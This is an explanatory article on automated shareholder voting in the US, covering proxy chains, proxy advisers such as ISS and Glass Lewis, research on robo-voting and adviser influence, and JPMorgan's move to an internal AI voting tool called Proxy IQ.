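# Automated shareholder voting and corporate accountability

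## How a shareholder's vote is cast and who controls it

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors and approve or reject certain major decisions, usually at an annual meeting. Each share normally carries one vote. In the United States, mutual funds, pension funds and other pooled accounts now hold most shares. The firms that run those accounts usually cast the votes, and the savers whose money bought the shares rarely receive a ballot.

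*Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) puts the number of US corporate elections at about 250,000 a year. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, reported voting on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in the US and abroad in 2022. Most US shareholder meetings take place between March and June, according to *Shareholder Voting*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

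Large investors vote mostly by rule because nobody can study so many questions one by one in four months. They write a policy, or buy one from a proxy adviser (a firm that sells voting research and recommendations), and apply it to every ballot, often through software. Automated shareholder voting covers this practice and some newer ones: standing instructions that run until someone cancels them, votes that copy those of other shareholders, and AI models that read the documents and propose or cast a vote. All of these methods use a vote that someone already holds, and the holder is often not the person whose money is at stake.

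### What shareholders vote on

Corporate law in the United States is mostly state law, and many of the largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its statute is the usual reference. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a yearly meeting to elect directors, who hire and oversee the chief executive. If a board fails to hold the meeting, any shareholder can ask the state's Court of Chancery to order one.

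Director elections are binding, but by default a candidate needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any rival for the seat. Most candidates have no rival, and the SEC's *Spotlight on Proxy Matters* notes that an unopposed director can win with a single vote. Shareholders who object can "withhold" their votes, which may influence the board's later choices but does not keep the candidate out. Some companies have instead adopted a majority standard, which lets shareholders vote against a nominee. Directors rarely lose under either standard. *ProxyPulse* (2025), an annual count by Broadridge, which handles ballots for more than 1,000 brokers and custodian banks, covers 22,797 directors who stood for election in the first half of 2025. They won 91.8% of the votes on average, and 473 of them, about 2%, received less than half.

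Mergers also need shareholder approval, and that vote is also binding. The regular vote on executive pay, known as say-on-pay, is advisory, so a board that loses it may lawfully pay the executives anyway. Average support in say-on-pay votes was 87.5% in 2025.

Shareholders can also propose resolutions, on subjects such as political spending or climate disclosure. Most proponents word these as requests, so the board can decline them even if a majority votes in favor. A resolution that changes the bylaws, the company's internal rules, can be binding. In Delaware, for instance, the board cannot repeal a bylaw adopted by shareholders that sets the vote a director needs to be elected. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that investors submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. Average support rose from 24.3% to 27.9%.

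That channel may narrow further under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), a proposal published on 16 September to abolish the federal rule on when companies must include shareholder proposals in their voting materials. State law and each company's own documents would then determine when companies must include them. Companies would also have more freedom to decide how to cast the votes they hold for absent shareholders on proposals missing from the ballot, unless a shareholder opts out.

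### Proxies, quorum and majorities

Shareholders usually vote by proxy instead of attending the meeting. A proxy is a written authorisation for someone else, often a member of the company's management, to vote the shares as the shareholder directs. A Delaware proxy lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period. The board normally fixes a record date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, and whoever owns the shares on that date can vote them, even if they sell them before the meeting.

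Shareholders can act at a meeting only if there is a quorum, the minimum number of shares present in person or by proxy. Delaware's default is a majority of the shares entitled to vote, though a company may choose another figure of at least one third. In practice, attendance is well above either level, averaging 84% in 2026 according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026).

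Whether a resolution has majority support depends on which shares are counted. The two common standards are a majority of votes cast, which counts only votes for and against, and a majority of shares outstanding, which counts every outstanding share, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. Delaware applies the outstanding-shares standard to most mergers. Its default for ordinary resolutions is a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote, so abstentions have the same effect as votes against, but absent shares are not counted.

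Suppose a company has 100 million shares, all entitled to vote on a resolution, and 80 million are present. Holders of 38 million vote for it, holders of 34 million vote against it, and holders of 8 million abstain.

| Standard | Denominator | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 72 million | 52.8% | Passes |
| Shares present and entitled to vote | 80 million | 47.5% | Fails |
| Shares outstanding | 100 million | 38.0% | Fails |

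A large holder that abstains or stays away can therefore change a result without anyone changing their mind.

### From a saver to the company's count

Take a nurse who saves for retirement through her employer's plan and has picked an index fund, a fund that holds every stock in a published list in fixed proportion. One of those stocks is a carmaker. The nurse is the beneficial owner in the economic sense, because she bears the gain or loss. (The SEC uses the term more narrowly, for someone who holds shares through a bank or broker.)

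She has no vote at the carmaker because she owns shares of the fund, and the fund owns the carmaker's shares, according to *Asset Management Fundamentals Proxy Voting* (2025), a primer from the securities-industry trade group SIFMA. Some funds now ask investors for their views on voting, but the law does not require them to. Her employer's plan typically has no vote either. According to training slides from the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans (IFEBP), the fund votes the underlying shares.

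The retirement plan does get a vote on the fund's own business, such as the election of the fund's directors. Broadridge (2019) describes three arrangements: the employer holds all the votes, the savers hold them, or the savers vote and the employer can then vote any unvoted shares in the same proportions, which is known as "echo" voting.

A public pension fund that hires a manager to run a separate account has more control over voting than the nurse, because it can either keep the vote on its shares or delegate it to the manager.

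The board of the nurse's fund has authority over the vote. It typically delegates this to the asset manager, the firm that invests the money (US law calls it an investment adviser), and keeps oversight, according to *Proxy Voting*, a page from the Independent Directors Council. The manager has most of the discretion. Its stewardship team sets the voting policy, decides the votes and meets companies, sometimes with a proxy adviser's help. The manager has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the interests of the fund and its investors. The fund must also publish its votes every year on Form N-PX, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association. The nurse can therefore look up how her fund voted on the carmaker's board only after the vote.

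Everyone further along the chain is supposed to pass the decision on unchanged. The custodian, a bank that keeps the fund's securities, confirms how many shares the fund held on the record date. A voting platform issues an electronic ballot for those shares, collects the stewardship team's choices and sends them to the company's tabulator, who counts them. The carmaker's register usually lists Cede & Co., the nominee of the central US securities depository, rather than the fund or the custodian. Before each meeting, Cede & Co. passes its voting rights to custodians and brokers in bulk.

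Shareholder voting is almost entirely digital, and the processing of votes is rather concentrated. Broadridge processed a record 600 billion shares in the 2026 season, and over 96% of the shares voted came in electronically. The company has since expanded by buying Proxymity, as reported in Global Custodian's *Broadridge acquires Proxymity in landmark deal for digital proxy voting*.

If the nurse had bought the carmaker's shares herself through a broker, she would have received a voting instruction form, and the broker would have cast her vote as she directed. If she ignored the form, the broker could use its own judgement only on routine matters. Stock exchange rules bar brokers from voting at their own discretion on executive pay and in nearly all director elections. In *Mass Corporate Governance*, a 2026 law-review article, Griffin finds it hard to defend that funds are effectively required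 to vote at their own discretion while brokers mostly may not, when an investor can buy the same basket of stocks through either. Griffin grants that funds and brokers differ legally, but doubts that the differences justify opposite rules. Fund managers have voting staff today largely because regulators gave them a reason to hire them.

### Who holds the shares and who votes them

In 2025, retail investors (individuals with their own brokerage accounts) held 29% of the shares in Broadridge's data, and institutions held 71%. Retail investors voted 28.0% of their shares, slightly less than the roughly 30% they voted in the previous four years. Institutions voted 76.6%, down from 83.0% in 2021, mainly because smaller institutions voted less at small companies. Randall reports that in 2026 individuals owned 6 billion more shares than the year before and voted 2 billion more.

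Multiplying stock ownership by turnout in the 2025 data gives institutions about 87% of votes and individuals 13%. Câmara and colleagues write that institutions cast over 70% of votes, but that figure is the share of stock institutions own. Their share of votes must be larger because their turnout is far higher than that of individuals.

Among institutional shareholders, the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are often called the Big Three. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst reported in 2022, in a passage that Griffin quotes, that the three held more than 20% of the shares of companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US firms, and cast almost 25% of the votes. Their share of the votes was larger because some shareholders don't vote. If only 80 of every 100 shares are voted, a holder who votes 20 shares casts a quarter of the votes. In December 2018,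 one of the three was the largest shareholder at 438 of the 500 companies.

A block with a quarter of the vote seldom decides a corporate election alone, because most are lopsided. Câmara and colleagues studied 489,657 elections between 2003 and 2018 and found that the typical margin of victory was 67%, and that only 2.7% of elections had a margin under 5%. The block matters most in these close votes, which can include fights over board seats and disputed shareholder proposals.

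### The principal-agent problem

The nurse depends on people whose interests differ from hers and whose work she cannot easily check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the nurse as principal. Its classic statement in corporate law is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described companies whose shareholders were too numerous and scattered to hold the managers to account. Later scholars called the losses that owners suffer when managers serve themselves "agency costs". Around 1990 some of them, including Bernard Black, looked to large institutional shareholders to do the monitoring that small ones could not.

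Institutional investors held 6.1% of US corporate equity in 1950 and 65% in 2017, according to Bebchuk and Hirst. As their holdings grew, more savers came to depend on two agents, the institution that holds the shares and the managers who run the company. Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon wrote in 2013 of "the agency costs of agency capitalism", meaning that institutions that monitor managers need monitoring too.

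John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, took the concern furthest in a 2018 paper on "the problem of twelve". He predicted that control of most public companies would soon be "in the hands of a dozen or fewer people", which he considered a problem of legitimacy as well as efficiency. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) describes the result as Berle and Means inverted, since the concentrated power now lies on the shareholders' side. "Control" is a strong word for about a quarter of the votes, split among three competing firms. But Coates's worry about accountability applies even if the firms have something less than control, because the nurse can sell her fund but did not choose the people who vote its shares and cannot remove them.

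Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have very little reason to vote well, because a manager pays the full cost of stewardship and keeps only a tiny share of the benefit. Index funds charge roughly 0.03% to 0.05% of assets a year. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of the carmaker's stock and raises its value by 1% through careful stewardship. The fund's investors gain $10 million, but at a fee of 0.04%, the manager gains only $4,000 a year. If the work cost $50,000, the manager would need more than 12 years of those extra fees to recover it.

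Competition makes this worse because rival index funds hold the same carmaker and benefit from the same rise without spending anything. A manager that raised its fees to pay for research would lose clients to them. The fund cannot sell the shares either, because it must hold whatever is in the index.

Figures that Bebchuk and Hirst published in 2019, and that Hu and colleagues repeat, fit the argument. For each $1 billion it had invested in a company, BlackRock devoted fewer than four person-days and less than $5,000 a year to stewardship there. Vanguard and State Street devoted about half as much. Across the three firms, stewardship took less than 0.2% of fee income. These figures describe the teams of that time and measure effort, which is only a rough guide to the quality of the votes.

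Asset managers reply that their size and long holding periods give them every reason to care about how companies are governed. An index fund will hold the carmaker's shares for as long as the company stays in the index, so bad governance hurts the fund's investors for years, and a firm with trillions of dollars in shares profits from even a slight improvement across companies. ICI, which speaks for the fund industry, studied funds' votes from 2007 to 2009 and concluded that funds take voting seriously and favour proposals they expect to raise the value of companies. However, voting records cannot show how much the funds knew about each company.

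The reply does have force for the work of writing general voting rules. Suppose a manager with $5 trillion in shares writes a better rule on board independence, and the rule lifts the value of the whole portfolio by 0.1%. At the same 0.04% fee, the manager earns an extra $2 million a year, enough to pay several analysts but not to examine thousands of companies closely. Managers therefore have more incentive to write general rules than to judge each company separately. Griffin's phrase "mass corporate governance" describes the result, a high volume of votes based on little that is specific to any one firm. Investors can also get such rules from a proxy adviser, which can spread the cost of writing and applying one set across many clients.

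## Proxy advisers and votes cast automatically on their advice

Two firms dominate the American market for voting advice. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the larger, has more than 1,500 institutional clients that vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). Glass Lewis opened in 2003 and says it serves more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds, according to Dina's *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (2026). Câmara and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them, Chong Shu, showing that the two firms together had 91% of the mutual-fund business in 2021.

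### How advice came to look like legal protection

ISS was starting up in 1987, but regulation created much of the later demand for its product. In 1988 the Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pension plans, wrote in the Avon letter that managing a plan's shares includes voting them, and that managers must vote for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. In 2003 an SEC rule extended this principle to investment managers generally. The SEC wrote in the text accompanying the rule that a manager would not necessarily breach its duty by skipping a vote, for instance if voting cost more than it was worth to the client. Most managers nevertheless chose to vote on everything.

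Fund managers also had to worry about conflicts of interest. Suppose the manager of the nurse's index fund also hopes to run the carmaker's pension plan. A vote against the carmaker's board might lose it that business, and a vote for the board might look like an attempt to win it. Under the SEC's 2003 text, quoted in Malenko and Shen (2018), the manager could show that a vote was free of conflict by following a policy fixed in advance and based on an independent third party's recommendations. In 2004 SEC staff wrote one letter to ISS and another to a smaller rival, Egan-Jones, indicating that managers could avoid their own conflicts by handing votes to a proxy adviser. The staff have since withdrawn both letters.

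The director of the SEC's investment management division gave this history in an early 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. The director conceded that the agency may have led managers to see bought advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor", and that it was slow to step in when managers began outsourcing ordinary votes as well as conflicted ones. The speech is openly hostile to proxy advisers, but this admission is more credible because it goes against the agency's own interest.

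Legal comfort explains why funds buy advice, but not why they buy it from two firms, since Egan-Jones had a letter too. The more likely reason is scale, since a firm with 1,500 clients can spread its costs over more clients than a small rival can. Shu's public-records requests showed that the largest public pension funds paid between $50,000 and $500,000 a year. Similarly, in *Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026), the cost of voting is mostly fixed while the benefit grows with the size of the holding, and the cheapest option for a mutual fund is to follow an adviser such as ISS.

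### From a published guideline to a cast vote

Each adviser publishes a benchmark policy, its standard set of voting rules, before the season begins. ISS, for example, generally recommends voting against a director who attended fewer than 75% of board meetings. Suppose one of the carmaker's directors attended 70%. The adviser's researcher finds the figure in the company's documents, applies the rule and recommends a vote against. Câmara and colleagues describe much of the work as finding facts that show whether a proposal meets a set criterion, without estimating what the proposal is worth. Other rules lead to a closer review instead of a set recommendation, and those cases depend more on the adviser's judgement.

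The fund's stewardship team then receives a report, a recommendation and, on the voting platform, a ballot with the choices already filled in. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) describes the process at Glass Lewis, whose platform, Viewpoint, competes mainly with those run by ISS and Broadridge. If the fund uses the benchmark policy, the software fills in the benchmark recommendations. If the fund has a custom policy, meaning rules that the fund chose and the adviser applies, the software fills in the results of those rules.

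The fund also decides in advance when the platform should submit a ballot that nobody has touched. Most Glass Lewis clients choose four days before the meeting. Some have the ballot sent as soon as the recommendation arrives, and others switch automatic submission off. To override the default, someone has to open the ballot, change a choice and submit it by hand. The nurse's fund can therefore vote against the carmaker's director even if no one there has read the director's name. If the carmaker announces three days before the meeting that its attendance figure was wrong, the platform has usually submitted the vote already.

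A fund can still decide for itself how to vote, but this takes effort that following a proxy adviser's advice does not. The SEC's director remarked on how much effort it takes to override a default in any setting.

### How many votes the advice moves

Funds and their advisers agree most of the time, but they would do so even without any influence, because both support most of management's proposals. In 2017 funds supported almost 94% of these proposals and ISS recommended supporting about 93%, according to ICI's *Funds and Proxy Voting*. If each had decided independently and at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 88% of proposals (0.94 × 0.93 for both in favour, plus 0.06 × 0.07 for both against). An agreement rate of 90% is therefore very weak evidence of influence.

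Comparing items that ISS supported with items that it opposed is more informative. Malenko and Shen did this for 2,020 say-on-pay votes in 2010 and 2011. Average support was 93.2% where ISS was in favour and 68.9% where it was against, a gap of 24 points. But shareholders may dislike the same pay plans as ISS for the same reasons. ISS made this argument in 2012, writing that its policies rest on "principles and approaches which are shared by many investors".

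To separate the recommendation from the quality of the pay plan, Malenko and Shen used a quirk in ISS's rules. In those two years ISS began with a screen. It compared each company's total shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) with the median for its industry, once over one year and once over three. A company below the median on both measures got an in-depth review of its pay. A company that beat either median was likely to get a favourable recommendation without one. The screen comes down to a single number:

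*M* = the larger of (one-year return − industry median) and (three-year return − industry median)

ISS carried out the review if *M* was below zero. A company at −1 point is much like one at +1, and which side of zero it lands on is close to chance, because the returns depend on share prices on a particular day and the median depends on every other company in the group. But the company at −1 was much more likely to get a negative recommendation. Comparing the two is an example of regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just either side of an arbitrary line and attributes any jump in the outcome to whatever changes at the line.

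On Malenko and Shen's graphs, the chance of a negative recommendation jumps by about 20 percentage points at zero, and support for the pay plan falls by about 5. Only one company in five had its recommendation changed by the line, so that fifth must account for the whole fall:

effect of a negative recommendation = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points of support

Their formal estimate, from 403 votes within 5 points of the line, is also about 25 points.

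Several checks support this result. ISS dropped the screen in 2012, and that year support no longer fell at the cutoff. In 2010 and 2011, support for directors at the same companies didn't fall at the cutoff either, even though the same investors were voting at the same meetings. Glass Lewis's recommendations didn't jump at the cutoff, so the effect doesn't include that firm's influence.

The study's weakness is its small sample. Close to the cutoff, the jump in negative recommendations is statistically weak. Its F-statistic, a standard measure of strength, is about 4.5, and researchers usually want at least 10. The F-statistic passes 10 when companies within 7 points of the cutoff are included, and the estimated effect barely changes. Malenko and Shen also warn against applying the result to other kinds of proposal.

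The causal effect, 25 points, is surprisingly close to the plain gap of 24. If ISS and investors had often reached the same verdict independently, the plain gap should have been larger. Malenko and Shen suggest that few shareholders may have done their own research, or that many did but looked at different things from ISS. ISS's reply about shared principles fits neither explanation very well. But the closeness of the two figures is only weak evidence against that reply, because the causal estimate is imprecise and an effect of 15 points would also be compatible with the data.

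The effect varied a lot around the average. A negative recommendation reduced support by about 41 points where institutional ownership was spread among many holders and 21 where it was concentrated, which fits the idea that investors with small stakes rely on ISS most.

Even a 25-point drop in support seldom defeats a pay plan. All 1,764 plans that ISS supported got a majority, and so did 227 of the 256 it opposed. The pressure on boards comes mostly from the embarrassment of a low vote. Malenko and Shen cite earlier research finding that more than 70% of US companies with at least 30% dissent later changed their pay policies.

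### Funds that almost always follow

An average effect cannot show whether many funds are slightly influenced by the advice or a few follow it completely. The second practice is called robo-voting, in which a fund almost always votes as its adviser recommends, without separate review.

In the best-known estimate, *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, Iliev and Lowry (2015) found that over 25% of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. Their 2013 summary defines this reliance as agreeing with ISS on nearly all items throughout a five-year period. The test is suitably demanding, since two unconnected voters would often agree anyway. Funds that stood to gain more from research, or could do it more cheaply, were less likely to follow ISS. They also earned higher risk-adjusted returns, though this may only mean that well-run funds are good at both voting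 and investing.

*Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2021) describes a "substantial and growing number" of index-type funds that mechanically follow their advisers. It concludes that activists can influence corporate elections by winning over ISS, without persuading the funds. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2023) identifies the pre-filled ballot as one reason automatic voting has become easier.

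Matsusaka and Shu also asked whether advice leads funds to vote as they would have if they had informed themselves. Most funds don't routinely disclose which adviser they use, so Matsusaka and Shu (2022) inferred it from the format of each fund's yearly voting report, which ISS and Glass Lewis lay out differently. To identify funds that had informed themselves, they used records of who had opened company filings on the SEC's website before the election. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the study covered 155 mutual funds and more than 6 million votes between 2004 and 2017. The summary describes as surprising the finding that ISS's advice did not lead funds to vote as they would have if informed.

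All of these studies compare a fund's votes with the adviser's benchmark policy, because that is the policy outsiders can see. Until recently, researchers took departures from the benchmark as a sign that a fund was making its own voting decisions.

### Evidence from inside Glass Lewis

Hu and colleagues obtained Glass Lewis's records, covering 333 institutions and 25,046 funds that voted at more than 31,000 US meetings between 2011 and 2017. About 80% of the funds received custom recommendations. Most had rules written for them, and only 1.4% of all funds chose a ready-made policy, such as one for Catholic investors or public pension funds.

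The records do not contain the custom recommendations, so Hu and colleagues inferred them from ballots that the platform appeared to have submitted automatically, since these must follow whatever the software filled in. The table gives the share of these ballots that matched the benchmark on every item.

| Funds | All meetings | Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | Meetings with a governance proposal |
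|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark policy only | 95.4% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Any custom policy | 74.5% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Medium or high customisation | 67% | 50.5% | 54% |

The first row would be 100% if the method identified automatic ballots perfectly. After allowing for the method's error, custom advice differed from the benchmark on at least 20% of ballots. A ballot with ten items counts as different even if only one item differs, so the share of individual votes that differ must be smaller.

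These findings mean that robo-voting also includes automatic votes that depart from the benchmark. A fund with a custom policy can depart from the benchmark on a quarter of its ballots without anyone looking at any of its ballots. Such a fund seems independent in its public voting record, and researchers have counted it as independent. Only 36% of ballots in the data were cast manually. Many of the automatic ballots departed from the benchmark, and older studies could not identify them as automatic because they could measure only agreement with the benchmark.

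The same findings weaken the claim that two firms dictate the result. In its own defence, ISS reported that about 86% of the shares voted through it in 2022 were linked to clients' custom policies. The comparable figure at Glass Lewis was about 76%. ISS's general counsel described the firm's job as producing "vote recommendations that flow from the client's chosen policies and guidelines".

A policy can count as custom while differing little from the benchmark. Glass Lewis sorts its clients into three levels of customisation, and the lowest involves only "a few tweaks" to the benchmark. Clients at that level matched the benchmark on 80–90% of automatic ballots. The 80% customisation figure also counts every small account that a manager runs as a separate fund. Among institutions, which usually make the decision, about 55% customised. But larger investors customised more, and clients with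 medium or high customisation held 77% of the assets in the sample.

The data also stop in 2017 and cover only investors that vote through Glass Lewis. The researchers know which clients were customising in 2020 and 2022, and infer from interviews and further tests that the same clients were probably doing so earlier.

#### Where the attention goes

Hu and colleagues used the timestamps on ballots as a new way to measure attention. They counted a vote as automatic if it was cast on the fund's automatic submission date, or four days before the meeting, and as manual otherwise. To check that manual votes involve more thought, they looked at funds with no custom policy and found that these departed from the benchmark more often when they voted manually. The measure still gives the wrong result when a stewardship team studies a ballot, agrees with it and lets it be submitted automatically, or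 when an employee submits one manually without reading it.

Funds voted by hand more often when a meeting included a fight over board seats or when an adviser opposed management. Within the same fund family, funds with custom policies voted by hand less often overall. But across the sample, funds with custom policies increased their manual voting more than other funds did when a meeting was contentious. Hu and colleagues conclude that writing rules in advance frees time for the votes where research is most useful. Clients can also set the platform to alert them to particular kinds of proposal.

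In 2019 the SEC raised the idea of banning pre-filled ballots and automatic submission. Hu and colleagues think a ban could backfire, because a team forced to handle every ballot would have less time for the important ones, and fewer funds would find a custom policy worth paying for. That seems right for large managers with stewardship teams. It is less persuasive for funds that follow the adviser's benchmark policy without reviewing the votes, since they already spend no time on the important ballots.

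Customisation also moves the decision only part of the way towards the person whose money is at stake. The carmaker's director now loses the vote of the nurse's fund under a rule that the fund's manager chose, rather than one that ISS or Glass Lewis chose, but the nurse had no part in choosing either rule.

### Why the advice might lean

Critics, mostly Republicans in recent years, say that the benchmark policies favour environmental and social causes more than most investors do. The usual explanations are the advisers' own politics or money from interested parties. Câmara and colleagues use a mathematical model to offer a third explanation, which is that an adviser with no politics could adopt such policies simply to maximise profit.

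In the model every proposal has a financial return *r* and a social return *s*, such as lower carbon emissions. Each fund puts a weight *θ* between 0 and 1 on the social return, so a proposal is worth

*θs* + (1 − *θ*)*r*

to it, and the fund wants to vote yes if the total is positive. The funds don't know *r* and *s*. They buy a yes-or-no recommendation from an adviser that has picked a weight of its own, *α*, and recommends yes when *αs* + (1 − *α*)*r* is positive. Funds also differ in how much they care about their voting record, a quantity the model calls *λ*. A fund that advertises its votes to attract socially minded savers cares a great deal. A small index fund may hardly care.

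An adviser can charge more to clients who care more, so it sets *α* at the average of its clients' *θ*, weighted by *λ*. For example, an adviser might have five client funds of equal size. Four have *θ* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1, and the fifth, a socially responsible fund, has *θ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 4. The weighted average is (4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 8 = 0.5. At *α* = 0.5, a proposal with a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1 has a value of +0.5, so the adviser recommends voting yes. For the four ordinary funds, the value is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, but they follow the advice because in the model slanted advice is still better than none. The proposal passes by five votes to none, though it would have failed by four to one if the funds had had full information.

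Competition doesn't necessarily solve this. Two advisers would split the market, each serving the weighted average of its own clients, and the advice could suit the middle investor better or worse than before. The results match what informed shareholders would choose only when there are as many advisers as kinds of investor.

In the model, a lean can arise without bad faith. This doesn't establish that one did, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that socially responsible funds care most about their records. Hu and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. On environmental and social proposals, Glass Lewis clients with custom policies were spread fairly evenly on both sides of the benchmark, as one would expect if Glass Lewis aimed somewhere near the average. On board elections and pay, the clients tended to be easier on management than Glass Lewis was. The benchmark does seem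 to lean there, but toward strictness with boards, which has little to do with carbon emissions. Custom policies also reduce the problem, since the ordinary funds in the example could pay for a recommendation at *α* = 0.1, though with *λ* = 1 they may not care enough to do so.

### Selling advice to both sides

ISS also has a subsidiary, ISS Corporate Solutions, that sells advice on matters such as executive pay to companies whose ballots ISS judges. Consulting brought in 30% of ISS's revenue in 2013, according to the annual report of MSCI, its owner at the time. The carmaker might buy this advice because it hopes for a better recommendation or fears a harsh one. ISS says that legal, physical and technological barriers separate the two businesses and that it discloses the relationships to its investor clients. Those clients can ask for a list of the corporate customers, but ISS forbids using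 the list for research, so outsiders can only test indirectly whether buying advice affects recommendations.

The arrival of Glass Lewis, which does no corporate consulting, provides one test of whether ISS favoured its consulting customers. Glass Lewis extended its coverage from company to company between 2004 and 2011. If ISS had been going easy on customers, a rival's report on the same company would have made the favouritism easier to spot, and ISS should have become stricter mainly at companies likely to be customers. This is what happened at the 1,000 largest companies, which stand in for customers here. After Glass Lewis began covering them, ISS's support for shareholders' governance proposals rose by 11.9 percentage points more than at other companies, and its opposition to management's pay plans rose by 4.3 points more. Director elections as a whole showed no such difference, perhaps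 because published rules leave less room for favours.

A company's size is only a rough indicator of whether it is a customer, and ISS may have learned more from a second opinion about large companies than about small ones. The pattern is consistent with a conflict of interest but does not prove one. It is also hard to reconcile with the other main complaint about the advisers. A firm seeking corporate customers would be too lenient with boards, but companies usually complain that ISS is too harsh.

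On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said that it did not intend to use antitrust law to stop ISS from operating. The letter had relied on the understanding that ISS would not advise on companies' operations, and in the department's view its consulting business now does so. The department also said that the concentration of the market raises significant competition concerns, but that proxy advice is "not inherently problematic". Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026) discusses the withdrawal alongside an antitrust suit that Florida's attorney general filed in November 2025, a presidential executive order on the industry in December 2025, and laws proposed or enacted in at least thirteen states.

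### The end of the Glass Lewis benchmark

In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing a single house recommendation on each proposal. It explained in a position paper that "a single perspective is no longer sufficient", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). The announcement followed Republican criticism of the firm's positions on diversity and the environment. The change also made commercial sense because, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Glass Lewis Elaborates on Policy Shift* (2025), a majority of the firm's clients already used a custom policy or a ready-made one on a particular theme.

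Glass Lewis has since dropped two perspectives it first considered, one that leaned towards management and another for activist owners. *Glass Lewis Provides Update on Advisory Approach* (Lynn, 2026) reports the four perspectives that the company put to clients in August 2026. *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), an alert from the pay consultants Meridian Compensation Partners, also forecasts who will use each one and how much it will matter.

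| Perspective | Approach | Likely users | Expected influence on pay and director votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Fundamentals | Relaxes governance standards where shareholder returns have been strong | Investors that vote mainly to comply with the rules | Limited |
| Foundational Governance | Applies core governance standards | US index funds and public pension funds | Substantial |
| Global Stewardship | Adds sustainability risks that are financially material | Global asset managers | Limited |
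| Sustainability Focused | Adds sustainability risks that may become material later | Sustainability-oriented managers, mostly in Europe | Negligible |

The new reports are due to start in September 2027, eight months later than first planned. Glass Lewis will keep its benchmark for the 2027 season with only limited changes, so companies whose financial year ends in December won't come under the new system until spring 2028. Clients are to confirm their choice of perspective in late July 2027.

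Meridian Compensation Partners expects little change in director and pay votes, partly because many clients already vote by custom policies and partly because the four perspectives may take similar approaches to governance and pay. If its forecast is right, most of the American investors that still rely on Glass Lewis will choose Foundational Governance, which would then serve as a benchmark without being called one. The bigger differences should appear on environmental and social proposals, where four sets of advice will replace one.

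Unlike Glass Lewis, ISS has no plans to drop its benchmark, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark*. From late 2027, ISS would therefore be the only one of the two with a single public recommendation on each proposal for companies and journalists to quote. That could make ISS more prominent even as custom policies reduce the number of votes that follow its benchmark.

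Glass Lewis says that technology, including AI, makes it practical to serve each client separately, and it is investing in that technology. In September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics. Dina reports that the combined firm will link investment analysis, company engagement and voting on one platform. The same technology also makes it easier for a large asset manager to do without a proxy adviser, as JPMorgan has chosen to do.

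## AI voting tools inside asset managers

In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm told clients in a memo that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies. It would instead use an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, to collect and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. According to Banking Dive, a trade news site, the memo described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in its US voting.

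JPMorgan stopped using the proxy advisers in stages. It had planned to remove their recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, and its staff no longer saw them in the 2025 season, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). On 1 April 2026, it also gave up the advisers' US research and data. Large investors often override an adviser's recommendations, as Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* notes, but they don't usually give up the research as well. If losing the recommendations changed JPMorgan's votes, the change should have begun in 2025, before Proxy IQ took over.

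Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), outside voting services still process all of the firm's ballots and decide some votes where it has a conflict of interest. They also have full voting authority over one group of index strategies and may vote on companies that only the firm's index-tracking portfolios own. Staff may still read third-party research on companies outside the US.

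### How much Proxy IQ automates

AI voting tools differ in how much they leave to staff. Some summarise the facts, and staff choose the vote. Others also recommend a vote, which staff accept or change. Others submit the vote unless somebody stops them. There is little difference between recommending and submitting on platforms that pre-fill ballots and submit them automatically.

JPMorgan's own description best fits a tool that summarises information. The firm uses AI to "assess filings, aggregate data and summarize research", and its staff use the results to decide how to vote. Other accounts give the tool a larger role. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that it will take over recommendations as well as research, and the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would rely on AI to "make voting decisions". ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports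 that Proxy IQ will cover all aspects of US voting. JPMorgan plans to add vote execution to its internal platform, but this could simply mean that the platform will transmit choices staff have already made.

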